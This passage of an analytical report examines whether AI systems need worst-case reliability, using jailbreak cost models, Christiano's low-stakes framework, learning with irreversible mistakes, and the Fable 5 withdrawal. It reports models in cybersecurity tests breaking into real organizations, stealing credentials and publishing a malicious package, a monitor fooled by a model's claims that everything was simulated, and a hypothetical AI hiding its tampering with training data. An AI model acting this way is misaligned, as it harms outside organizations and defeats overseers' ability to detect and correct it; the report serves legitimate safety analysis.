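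Fable 5 held up better. Anthropic said that the US government, the UK institute and outside organizations had spent thousands of hours attacking its new models before launch without finding a universal jailbreak (Quartz, 2026). SecurityWeek reported that outsiders also found none in a further program of more than 1,000 hours that offered rewards. On 30 June, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that still nobody had found a universal jailbreak, although a narrower method found by Amazon researchers had prompted the government order that took the model offline that month. Anthropic considers full resistance to jailbreaks "probably impossible" for any AI model and doesn't treat its record as proof of safety.

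Both accounts of the institute's work come from the developers. OpenAI's deserves more trust on this point because it is unflattering to OpenAI. It's hard to say how much stronger Fable 5 was, since the public accounts don't show that the testers had equal time or access. It's also hard to extend the comparison to the next model, Fable 5.1, because the institute did not get to test it before its release, as eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported in September 2026.

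Over a longer period, the institute's results show safeguards improving without becoming unbreakable. Xander Davies, who leads its red team, the group that simulates attacks, has said that the time needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months for some models. But Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, also reported that the team had broken every system it tested. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a 40-fold difference in the effort needed, though only for certain kinds of malicious request. GPT-5.5, the predecessor of GPT-5.6, took six hours, according to The Decoder. Even if an expert charges $200 an hour, seven hours of work costs $1,400, which many criminal groups could afford. (Finding an expert who will do it may be the harder part.)

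### What holds attackers back

The evidence strongly supports the second premise of the reliability argument, that the failure rate on typical inputs does not show how often adversaries will succeed. It does not establish the stronger claim that determined adversaries will always find a failing input with the resources they have.

Blind repetition becomes too expensive when failures are rare enough. At one cent an attempt, finding a failure with a p of one in a billion costs $10 million on average. At one in a hundred trillion, the level that would keep ordinary use of ChatGPT fairly safe for a year, it costs $1 trillion. If p is that low on every reachable input, nobody can afford to find a failure by luck. The attacker hopes that p is much higher on some inputs and that the model's responses will help locate them.

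Developers also watch for people who search. OpenAI reviews accounts with a pattern of suspicious requests and may restrict or ban them. The cost model can include this. Suppose each attempt carries a probability b of a ban, and replacing a banned account costs a. Then

expected cost of the first success ≈ (c + b·a) / p

If each attempt has a 1% chance of a ban and a new account costs $10, the average cost of an attempt rises from 1 cent to 11 cents, and the success that cost $100 now costs $1,100. Bans can make a search much more expensive, but they stop it only if a is very high, for example if the attacker risks prison or has to prove a real identity for each account. Bans do little against planted instructions, because those reach the AI through the victims' accounts.

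A serious attack may also need many successes. OpenAI argues that harmful cyber operations take dozens to hundreds of turns, and that if each turn needs its own jailbreak, the attacker's cost rises exponentially. That is true if a failed attempt sends the attacker back to the beginning. Suppose each attempt costs one cent and one in 10,000 succeeds. With restarts, just two turns cost about $1 million. If the attacker can retry the failed turn instead, the cost rises only linearly, and 100 turns cost about $10,000. A universal jailbreak removes most of this protection. If it works on 75% of attempts and the attacker can retry, 100 turns take about 133 attempts, or $1.33.

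Many attackers will never make this much effort because an easier model is available. Someone whom Fable 5 refuses can try Grok, or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without an account that a company could ban. Davies put open-weight models at about 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones. They are also close behind in ability. The AI Security Institute found in 2026 that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier.

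This weakens the case for holding one company's model to the worst-case standard when its rivals' models would give the same help, because a jailbreak of the best-protected model then adds little danger. Anthropic's draft scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks accordingly gives its lowest rating to any that offers attackers nothing beyond their existing tools. But the argument doesn't apply to tasks that only the strongest model can do. For those tasks, an attacker has no easier substitute, at least for a few months, and has the most to gain from continuing to search.

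The limits on attackers may also weaken with time. If the price of an attempt falls by a factor of ten, so does c/p, unless the developer reduces p to match. Automation is also replacing some of the skilled labor. Anthropic has described how US and UK government testers built a system that gradually refined a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated method for generating universal jailbreaks of the best-defended systems. Developers can also run such searches and fix what they find before release. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, was until recently fairly pessimistic about defenses against malicious users but has become less so, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*.

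Even if the search stays expensive, only one person has to pay for it. If 1,000 people share a method that cost $14,200 to find, the cost works out to $14.20 per person, and the 999 who didn't do the search don't risk being detected during it. Anthropic's severity scale accordingly gives higher scores to methods that work on many tasks, take little skill to use and are easy to obtain.

Attackers who share a jailbreak risk losing it, because developers look for popular ones and block them. Timm and colleagues expected exact copies of public prompts to work poorly for this reason, so they adapted the prompts before testing. A small group that keeps its method secret can use it for longer, and the developer may not learn of it until after the harm is done.

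## Why one irreversible action changes the standard

The third premise of the reliability argument is about failures that do irreversible harm the first time, before a developer can fix the model. A developer who discovers a failure can usually retrain the model or block the input to keep it from happening again, and for most failures that is good enough. If a chatbot gives a thousand people a bad recipe before anyone complains, the company fixes it and nobody loses much.

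### Low stakes and high stakes

Christiano distinguished low-stakes from high-stakes situations in *Low-stakes alignment* (2021). A situation is low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, so that only the system's average behavior matters, over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. In a high-stakes situation, a single failure can do unacceptable harm before anyone can correct the system.

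When the stakes are low, a developer doesn't have to anticipate strange inputs. If users start sending something new, the system may handle it badly until the developer retrains it on those inputs. Each bad decision does little harm, and the total harm before the system improves is also small, so good average performance, kept up by retraining, is enough.

Christiano also gives a formal version. Suppose the system makes T decisions. Let ρ be the most that any one decision can matter, assuming the system behaves well in all later ones. Let k be the delay, counted in decisions, before the developer can retrain the system on what happened. The goal is that the total loss, compared with an aligned system, stays within a constant factor of

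ρ · k · √T

If ρ is $100, k is 10 and T is a million, this comes to $1 million, or an average of $1 per decision. After 100 million decisions the average is 10 cents, and it keeps shrinking toward zero even though the total keeps growing. But if a single decision can do $10 billion of damage, the same formula allows a loss of $100 trillion over the first million decisions, which is too large for the guarantee to be useful.

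For a chatbot, k is very large, since ChatGPT receives billions of messages in a week if retraining takes that long. The formula then allows a bigger loss than the system could cause by failing every time. It makes more sense to treat a week's traffic as one decision and set ρ to the most harm that the week's replies could do in total.

The √T comes from a theorem about convex problems, in which training can't get stuck at a solution that is best only among those nearby. Training a neural network isn't a convex problem. Christiano expects a similar result to hold for neural networks but can't prove it. The argument also assumes that people can score decisions correctly.

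Low stakes also require that AI systems can't quickly corrupt their own training. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano described an AI that runs a warehouse and learns from data about how well deliveries went. The AI replaces the data with better numbers. Somebody notices, and the episode goes into the training data as an example of bad behavior. The AI might learn from this to leave the numbers alone, or it might learn to stop any record of its next tampering from reaching the data center. If it succeeds in hiding the tampering, retraining can't correct it, because the training data is false from then on.

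A low-stakes situation can still be unsafe, and Christiano doesn't claim otherwise. Safeguards could be so extensive that any big change takes thousands of days of tiny steps. Things could still get steadily worse if people can't understand what the AI is doing at each step, because retraining helps only if somebody can recognize a bad decision.

### Size, permanence and speed

A harm can be large, impossible to undo, or unnoticed until it has happened, and it's easy to find cases that meet only one of these conditions. People who worry about irreversible actions often conflate the three.

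- A billing agent overcharges ten million customers by $50 each. The total is $500 million, but the company can find the error and refund the money.
- An agent sends a customer an email with a typo. Nobody can unsend it, and nobody much cares.
- A trading program makes a thousand slightly bad trades in a second. No human could have reacted in time, but the loss is a few dollars.

Even two of the conditions may not be enough. If an AI designs a bridge with a hidden flaw, a collapse would do large and permanent harm, but engineers have years to check the plans before anyone drives across.

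In Christiano's formula, size and permanence both affect ρ, because ρ measures only the harm that remains after later good decisions have repaired what they can. The $500 million overcharge therefore adds little more to ρ than the cost of sending refunds. Speed affects k, so a developer who can't make failures less harmful can still lower the stakes by catching them sooner.

Permanence also depends on who can repair the damage. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) call a state irreversible if a robot needs outside help to recover from it, such as when a robot arm has pushed an object off a table. The arm can't get the object back, but a person in the room could do it in seconds. Likewise, a deleted database is gone forever only if the company kept no copy. Other harms are permanent no matter who helps, because nobody can revive the dead or make a reader forget instructions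 they have read.

### Learning when mistakes are permanent

Learning theory, the mathematical study of how well algorithms learn from experience, usually measures success by regret. Regret is the gap between the reward the learner earned and the reward a good reference policy would have earned. A typical guarantee is that regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. For example, a learner that makes √T mistakes in T rounds makes 1,000 in the first million, an error rate of 0.1%, and the rate keeps falling.

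Now suppose that each mistake has a 1% chance of ending everything. The chance of surviving 1,000 mistakes is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%. As mistakes accumulate, disaster becomes almost certain, even though the learner's average performance keeps approaching perfect.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study a learner in this position. In each round, their agent sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The agent starts with no knowledge and never gets to start over. Its payoff in a round, μ, is the chance of getting through that round without a catastrophe, which here means any irreparable harm, including a serious medical error. To get the overall chance of avoiding catastrophe, the payoffs have to be multiplied rather than added:

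chance of no catastrophe = μ₁ · μ₂ · … · μ_T

The agent never sees its payoffs, because in real life people find out whether a disaster happened and not how likely it was.

Plaut and colleagues want the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe over all T rounds to approach the mentor's as T grows, while the share of rounds in which it asks for help approaches zero. Without further assumptions, this is impossible because, in the worst case, an agent that asks in a vanishing share of rounds is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would.

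The proof divides the possible inputs into many sections, each with its own safe action, so that advice about one section doesn't help in any other. With a million rounds, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, at least 9,000 sections never get a question, so the agent has to guess in them. If it guesses wrong in half of those, it takes about 450,000 wrong actions. Even if the average risk per wrong action is only one in 40,000, the agent's chance of surviving all of them is about one in 77,000.

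The positive result needs more assumptions, but its algorithm is fairly simple. The agent mostly follows an ordinary learning method, which keeps the number of mistakes low. Before it takes an action, it checks whether the mentor has recommended that action on a similar input. If not, it asks the mentor. This limits the harm from each mistake, because the agent acts on its own only in familiar situations. As T grows, both the extra risk of catastrophe and the share of rounds with a question go to zero. So an agent that can learn a task when mistakes are harmless can also learn it when they are permanent, as long as it can ask for help.

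That conclusion depends on having a good mentor. The agent is guaranteed only to be nearly as safe as the mentor, so the guarantee is useless if the mentor is careless. The mentor must also answer before the agent acts. A doctor supervising an AI may have time for this, but a backup driver in a car may have only a second.

The agent must also be able to apply advice from one situation to a similar one, which Plaut and colleagues call local generalization. Formally, using the mentor's advice for input x′ on input x changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most a constant L times the distance between x and x′. If two X-rays differ only in the size of a spot, 3 mm in one and 3.1 mm in the other, the same treatment should be about equally safe for both patients. Finally, the mentor's policy must come from a known family that is simple enough to learn under ordinary conditions.

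Local generalization probably holds for many questions people ask chatbots, but the chatbots don't always use it. For example, refusing is the right response to every paraphrase of the xenophobia question, but Phi-4 was far more likely to answer one wording than another.

A follow-up paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), extends the result from avoiding catastrophe to also earning a high reward. It illustrates the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". The agent has two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and it has no information about which is which. Some earlier guarantees avoid this difficulty by comparing the agent's performance only with what it could still achieve. By that measure, an agent stuck in Hell does perfectly, since every action there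 is equally bad.

Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It needs to recognize unfamiliar situations perfectly, which nobody knows how to do, and it may need to ask for help often. Ignoring constant factors, under their bound for a million rounds, the agent could ask for help in up to 3% of rounds if a single number describes each input, 53% with ten numbers, and 93% with a hundred.

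These results support the third premise to the extent that a low average failure rate gives no protection when mistakes are permanent. But they don't show that the agent must be right about every input on its own. It can be ignorant of most inputs and still be safe if it stops and asks its supervisor, so it makes more sense to apply the worst-case standard to the two together.

### Anthropic's undetected break-ins

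Detection can be slow even at a company that studies its models closely. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026), its models broke into the real systems of three outside organizations during safety tests. The models were supposed to attack fictional companies inside a closed simulation and find a hidden piece of information. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left a connection open.

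Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had attacked a real organization. Four of the six attacks were on the same organization. The models took login credentials, copied data and, in one case, published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. The earliest of these incidents dates from April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test. It had found all three incidents by the next day, so the earliest had gone unnoticed for between 85 and 114 days. The two organizations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed anything either.

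Even this review missed a January break-in, which Anthropic discovered only in August and disclosed on 9 September (The Straits Times, *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*). Anthropic (2026) explained that its first search had overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. Software flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents, which now comprised seven runs in total, and nothing else as serious.

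Seven in 481 million is about one in 69 million, a rate nearly 3,000 times lower than one in 23,500. The difference comes almost entirely from what Anthropic counted, since most of the additional transcripts gave the model little opportunity to attack anyone. The higher rate is more informative because it covers runs in which Anthropic believed the model could have reached the internet. Neither rate is an estimate of p for ordinary use. The models had instructions to attack something, and they ran without the safeguards that protect the released versions. (Anthropic at first blamed mainly the test setup, but later concluded that the models had also behaved badly.)

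### What the incidents show about irreversible harm

The damage was limited, and people can repair much of it. A company can replace stolen credentials, and it can restore the user account that one model deleted if it has a good backup. Copying personal data is harder to undo, because deleting the copies doesn't prove that nobody used them.

The malicious package shows that whether a response is fast enough depends on how quickly the harm happens. The public registry that hosted the package removed it within about an hour, far faster than three months. But by then 15 systems had installed it, and the model had used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages to inspect them. The package could have done more damage in that hour if less careful users had installed it.

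The incidents are therefore strong evidence of slow detection, but they don't show that an AI system is likely to cause a catastrophe. People would probably notice a catastrophic action in less than three months, because large harms tend to attract attention, as a power cut does within seconds. Slow detection is most dangerous with quiet harms, such as stolen data or hidden access to a system, which can grow for months. With a sudden disaster, the important question is whether anyone could have stopped it beforehand.

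Each run lasted between 10 and 34 hours, long enough for somebody to step in. In the run with the malicious package, the model settled on its plan around the 67th of its 1,881 actions and published the package around the 1,400th. A person watching would have had more than 1,300 actions in which to stop it, but nobody was watching closely enough.

Detection may already be getting faster. Anthropic tested its newer monitors on the incidents and found that the ones able to block a model while it works catch this behavior reliably. Another monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterward, missed the malicious package because the model kept writing that everything was simulated and the monitor accepted this. These tests used attacks Anthropic already knew about, so the monitors may do worse on new kinds of attack.

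### Making actions reversible

Agents don't often take actions that nobody can undo. For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude classified 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as editing a file or sending a message). Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. These figures are approximate because Claude could see only part of each customer's system. Nearly half the calls were for software engineering, where changes are often easy to undo. The irreversible share could be much higher in medicine or finance.

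If about 0.8% of actions are irreversible, a run as long as the one with the malicious package, which had 1,881 actions, would contain about 15 irreversible ones. A person could review 15 actions carefully, but would probably start clicking "approve" without reading long before reaching 1,881. Having a person review only the irreversible actions works only if software can recognize them before the agent takes them, and some, such as publishing a package, might look routine.

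Backups help with deletion and unwanted changes. They do nothing about copying, and they are useless if the agent can delete them too.

Delays give people time to notice a mistake. A bank can hold a large payment for a day and cancel it if the customer objects. But the delay has to be longer than it takes to detect the problem. Anthropic took more than a day to find the April incident, so a one-day hold would not have helped. Some actions also can't be delayed. A car that held every braking decision for review would be far more dangerous than one that sometimes braked by mistake.

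Approval prevents the harm only if the reviewer understands the action and keeps paying attention. New users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, let it act without approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users, so Anthropic reasonably suggests that they were still supervising it, but in a different way. That kind of supervision works well for a bad edit to a file but doesn't help once a message has been sent.

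Human approval may also be least common on the hardest tasks. In the data from outside customers, people were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex.

Some actions can't be corrected afterward, so the only safeguard is to prevent them. If a chatbot gives a would-be poisoner working instructions, the harm may not come until weeks later, but the company loses control as soon as the person reads the answer. Retraining the model the next day protects only against later poisoners. The case for a very low limit on p(x) is strongest for answers like that and for physical actions that could kill people. It is also strong for any action that would destroy backups, falsify logs or stop people from shutting the system down, because after that even an ordinary mistake could become permanent.

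## What the three premises imply, and where they claim too much

One formula combines the three premises of the reliability argument:

expected harm = N × the sum, over all inputs x, of q(x) · p(x) · h(x)

N is the number of inputs that reach the system in a given period, such as a day, and q(x) is the share of them that are x. Unlike D(x), the share of ordinary traffic, q(x) also counts inputs from attackers. p(x) is still the failure probability, and h(x) is the average harm when x produces a failure. Like Christiano's ρ, h(x) leaves out harm that somebody repairs afterward. It also leaves out harm that somebody prevents.

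Heavy use raises N, attackers change q, and irreversibility raises h. Even when all three conditions hold, a system's expected harm can be small if p is low enough on the inputs that matter.

### How attackers lead to a limit for each input

Suppose people send a billion queries a day and p · h averages a thousandth of a cent for ordinary queries. The expected harm is then $10,000 a day. Suppose also that one query in a million, or 1,000 a day, comes from an attacker. These queries would account for about one cent of that harm if they were ordinary, but they add $10 million a day if attackers have found an input that always causes a failure and does $10,000 of harm each time.

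Attackers who want to do as much harm as possible will pick the input with the largest p · h among those they know about and can send. A high p isn't enough, since an input that always makes a chatbot swear has a p of 1 but is useless to a poisoner. Many attackers have other aims. A thief wants the input that earns the most money, which may not be the one that does the most damage. The largest p · h is therefore an upper bound on the expected harm from any single query, but it doesn't predict what attackers will do.

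That bound is useful because a weighted average can never exceed the largest value in it. If p(x) · h(x) is at most L for every reachable input, then expected harm is at most N · L, however attackers change q. Dividing by h(x) gives the highest failure probability that each input may have:

p(x) ≤ L / h(x)

For example, if a developer receives a billion queries a day and will accept at most $1 million of expected harm a day, L is a tenth of a cent per query.

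| Harm from one failure | Highest allowed p(x) |
|---|---|
| A tenth of a cent or less | 1 (no limit) |
| 1 cent | 1 in 10 |
| $100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| $1 million | 1 in a billion |
| $100 billion | 1 in 100 trillion |

The premises support a strict limit on p(x) for grave failures and almost none for trivial ones. People often state the conclusion as a single very low limit for every kind of failure, which the premises don't support. This criticism mostly doesn't apply to Christiano's version, which forbids only catastrophes.

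The limit can be stricter than necessary, because it would keep harm within the budget even if all billion queries were the worst possible input. If a developer knew that attackers could send no more than 1,000 queries a day, and that nobody else would send the inputs they use, a limit a million times looser, $1,000 per query on those inputs, would hold the attackers' harm to the same $1 million. But few developers know how many attackers they have, and the number can jump overnight if someone posts a working jailbreak on social media.

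AI companies rarely set limits in this form. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), they mostly use capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model needs particular safeguards. These thresholds are a proxy for risk, and the paper warns that they make safeguards harder to justify because they aren't tied to a concrete accident. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) comes closer to the formula. It recommends that developers map the likelihood of each outcome against its severity and leave a margin of safety for errors in both.

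### Small and large failures in dollars

At a billion queries a day, a one-in-1,000 failure happens a million times a day. If each one costs a cent, the expected loss is $10,000 a day. A one-in-a-trillion failure happens about once in 1,000 days, but if it costs $100 billion, the expected loss is $100 million a day. The second failure is a billion times rarer than the first, but its expected daily loss is 10,000 times larger.

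The developer could cap the harm from the rare failure at $1 million, perhaps by limiting how much money an agent can move before a person checks. The expected loss would then fall to $1,000 a day, a tenth of the loss from the one-cent failure, even though p hasn't changed. To get the same reduction by improving the model, the developer would have to cut p from one in a trillion to one in a hundred quadrillion.

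The $100 million daily loss is an average. The actual loss would be zero on nearly every day and $100 billion about once every 2.7 years, with a 31% chance of at least one such day in the first year. A company can budget for $10,000 a day, but a $100 billion loss would bankrupt most companies and leave many victims with nothing. That is a good reason to make the limit on grave harms even stricter than the formula implies, or to give very large losses extra weight in h.

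Dollars are also a poor measure of some harms. *RADE* (2026), a framework for comparing deployed language models, leaves severe harms out of its sum of costs and instead sets a budget for them that the system must stay within. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) also avoids converting non-monetary harms into prices and adding them to financial ones. But *RADE* measures the probability of each kind of failure across a given pattern of use, and attackers can change that pattern. A limit on each input doesn't have this weakness. For deaths, a developer can use the same formula with h measured in lives.

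The formula also leaves out benefits. A hospital may reasonably accept more expected harm from a system that diagnoses cancer than from one that writes birthday cards, so the premises can't determine L by themselves.

### From reachable inputs to every conceivable one

An input that nobody can deliver has a q of zero, so it adds nothing to expected harm, no matter how badly the model would respond to it. For example, if a model controls the heating in an office building and its temperature sensor reports only values between −40 and 85 degrees Celsius, the model's response to a reading of 10,000 degrees can't affect anyone in the building. Some people still require acceptable behavior on every input anyone could imagine, which is more than limiting expected harm requires.

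But someone might replace the sensor, or break into the network and send false readings. Attackers control q, and they have good reason to look for inputs that the developer thought impossible. Developers also make mistakes about what is reachable. In the cybersecurity tests that led to real break-ins, Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but they did. Someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can also run a private copy and rewrite the standing instructions that only the developer was supposed to control.

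Guaranteeing safety for all inputs can also be simpler than working out which ones are possible. If the boiler has a mechanical cutoff at 90 degrees, an engineer can show that the water never gets hotter than that, whatever the sensor reports. But nobody has a comparable guarantee for a large language model, so requiring safety for all inputs makes an already difficult problem harder.

These replies justify counting an input as reachable if one plausible mistake or theft would let somebody deliver it. They don't extend to inputs that only a person who already controls the boiler could deliver, because that person can overheat the building without the model.

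### From a very small probability to zero

The best argument for demanding a probability of exactly zero is about what insurers call ruin, a loss from which nobody can recover. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) argues that a repeated risk of ruin will almost certainly lead to ruin eventually, however small the risk is each time. The reasoning is the same as for heavy use, except that the risk accumulates over years instead of queries.

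The arithmetic is right, but it depends on the risk staying above some fixed level forever. If the risk is 1% in the first year and halves every year after that, the total never exceeds 2%. AI risks may not fall like this, since more use and more capable models could raise them. Still, the argument supports limiting the total risk over the whole period in which people use such systems, and a developer can do that without eliminating it. The paper treats precaution as decisive only for ruin. For lesser harms, it allows people to weigh precaution against other considerations.

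Some people try to justify requiring p to be zero by treating human extinction as infinitely bad. Any p above zero then gives an infinite expected harm, so a one-in-ten chance of extinction counts as no worse than one in a trillion trillion. This rule would also forbid human actions. A biologist who goes to work has a minute chance of starting a plague that kills everyone, but also a minute chance of preventing one. The rule would therefore forbid both going to work and staying at home, so it couldn't help the biologist choose between them.

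*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) discusses a version of this problem. Its title refers to the principle that the worse a possible harm is, the less probable it has to be before people should take it seriously. The paper considers the objection, which philosophers call "Pascal's mugging", that a big enough alleged harm would rule out almost anything. It replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That answers the objection for AI development as a whole, but not for the demand that p(x) be zero on each input, where the probabilities may really be tiny.

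A more serious difficulty is that nobody knows these probabilities. *Probing the Improbable* (2008), which discusses possible disasters from particle physics experiments, points out that a risk estimate is only as good as the argument behind it. Suppose a safety report puts p at one in a trillion, but there is a 1% chance that its reasoning is wrong and p is really one in a billion. Then

p = 0.99 × (1 in a trillion) + 0.01 × (1 in a billion) ≈ 11 in a trillion

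This is 11 times the reported figure, and about 90% of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. Anyone enforcing a limit on p · h should therefore add a wide margin, especially when the claimed p is very low. But with the same 1% chance of error, even a claim that p is exactly zero would only justify assuming a p of about one in 100 billion.

A flat prohibition does have the practical advantage that people can tell when a system has broken it. A company that stands to make billions from a release has a motive to underestimate both p and h, and outsiders may struggle to prove it wrong. If the rule is "never give working instructions for a nerve agent", one transcript is enough to prove a violation. Srivastava keeps prohibitions like this separate from expected losses, so that no amount of business benefit can outweigh them. Such a prohibition makes sense as an instruction to a model and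 as a trigger for an investigation. It doesn't follow that one violation should take a product off the market, because that decision also depends on how often the violation would recur and how much harm it would do.

### From the model to the deployed system

The premises are about harm in the world, and a model causes harm only as part of a larger system of tools, permissions, filters and people. Srivastava divides the expected loss per query into the probability of a failure, the probability that the failure leads to harm despite the system's controls, and the average severity of that harm. In this report's notation, h(x) combines the last two.

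In one of Srivastava's examples, an agent handles refunds and the company's server rejects any over a set limit, whatever the model writes. Suppose that on some input the model approves a fraudulent $50,000 refund one time in 1,000. Without the limit, p · h is $50. With a limit of $100, it is at most 10 cents, but a developer who looked only at p would see no improvement, because the model is as easy to fool as before. The same developer could just as easily miss an increase in danger, since a model that seems harmless in a chat window may become dangerous when someone connects it to a bank account.

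Controls can matter even when an attacker defeats the model completely. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) considers a hypothetical company whose assistant could help novices do large-scale harm. It estimates the harm the assistant adds by multiplying the expected number of attempts a year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the damage from a success, then subtracting the harm that would happen without the assistant. In this model, safeguards work by slowing people down. Someone who could have reached a given chance of success in three weeks might need six, and some people will give up before then.

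Clymer and colleagues then simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly makes all the safeguards useless. The estimated risk didn't cross the company's limit until three months later, because each attempt takes at least two weeks and people don't all start at once. If the company can always repair its safeguards or restrict access within a month, it stays under the limit. During that month, the system fails the worst-case standard about as badly as possible, yet its expected harm remains acceptable. The three-month figure means little, because it comes from example settings in what they call a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They also say the approach suits slow harms much better than harms that happen fast or take only a few requests.

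There are good replies on behalf of judging the model alone. One model may run inside thousands of products, and its developer can't inspect the controls in all of them. If anyone can download the weights, there may be no controls. For some failures, such as instructions for a poison, the text itself does the damage, and no server stands between the reader and the harm. A capable AI might also disable the controls. And companies like to take credit for safeguards that don't work, so Srivastava would count a control only after tests have shown that it works under realistic failures. (Srivastava's own framework has had no empirical validation.)

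I think these replies show that p(x) for the model is the right thing to limit when its weights are public, when its words are enough to do the harm, or when nobody has tested the surrounding controls. They don't show that the model is always the right thing to judge.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

A dispute in June 2026 centered on many of these questions. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two systems built on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted organizations for defensive work.

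- On the evening of 11 June, Amazon told US officials that its researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.
- On 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that at 1 p.m. the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an order from the Commerce Department that barred foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company had no quick way to check nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone that night.
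- On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5 again. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, put their number at more than 100. Fable 5 stayed offline.
- On 30 June, the government lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day.

### The government's grounds and Anthropic's objections

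Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Commerce gave two legal grounds in its letter of 12 June. One was a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a rule against exports that carry an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve, and doubts that letting a foreigner use a model over the internet is an export. A customer of Anthropic sued on similar grounds.

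David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave a more specific reason the next day. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he said the jailbreak got past the barrier between the public model and Mythos's unrestricted cyber abilities. Sacks considered a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon serious almost by definition. The administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the model or withdraw it, and Amodei had refused.

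There may have been another reason for the export limits. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported a suspicion that a group linked to China had used Mythos and might copy it by training another model on its answers. Anthropic said the White House hadn't raised this when the two discussed the jailbreak. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026).

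Anthropic objected within hours of the order in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. It described the finding as narrow, saying that the method amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and that this had exposed a few minor, known vulnerabilities. It added that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a bypass. Anthropic also said that no company could currently prevent every jailbreak, and that recalling models over findings like this would essentially halt new releases across the industry.

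On 30 June Anthropic disclosed an important omission from the first statement: in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a vulnerability. But Anthropic's tests of other models supported the rest of its account. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, produced the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and had seen Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kinds of questions defenders normally ask. More than 120 security and technology professionals signed a letter asking the government to lift the controls, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*.

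### Which terms of the formula were in dispute

Everyone agreed that Amazon's method worked, so p was not small for the prompts in its report. They disagreed about p for other inputs. If the method had unlocked Mythos's full abilities, as Sacks implied, p would have been high for a huge range of dangerous requests. Anthropic answered that the method had unlocked only some low-risk tasks that the safeguards block as a precaution. No public evidence contradicts this, but the UK's AI Security Institute had reported progress toward a universal jailbreak on the day of the release, which was reason to worry that other methods might work.

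The deeper disagreement was about h. Anthropic measured harm against what attackers could already do with other tools, so Fable 5 adds no harm if GPT-5.5 gives the same help. Its draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks follows the same principle. One example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw that month would have been severe, but the same response would be rated zero today because every scanner detects it.

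The scale is fairly close to the formula in other ways. Anthropic scores four things. The gain in an attacker's abilities affects h, while the method's breadth, ease of use and availability mostly affect p and q. Anthropic adds the scores instead of multiplying them, but each step on the final scale is several times more severe than the last, so adding scores is roughly the same as multiplying the underlying quantities.

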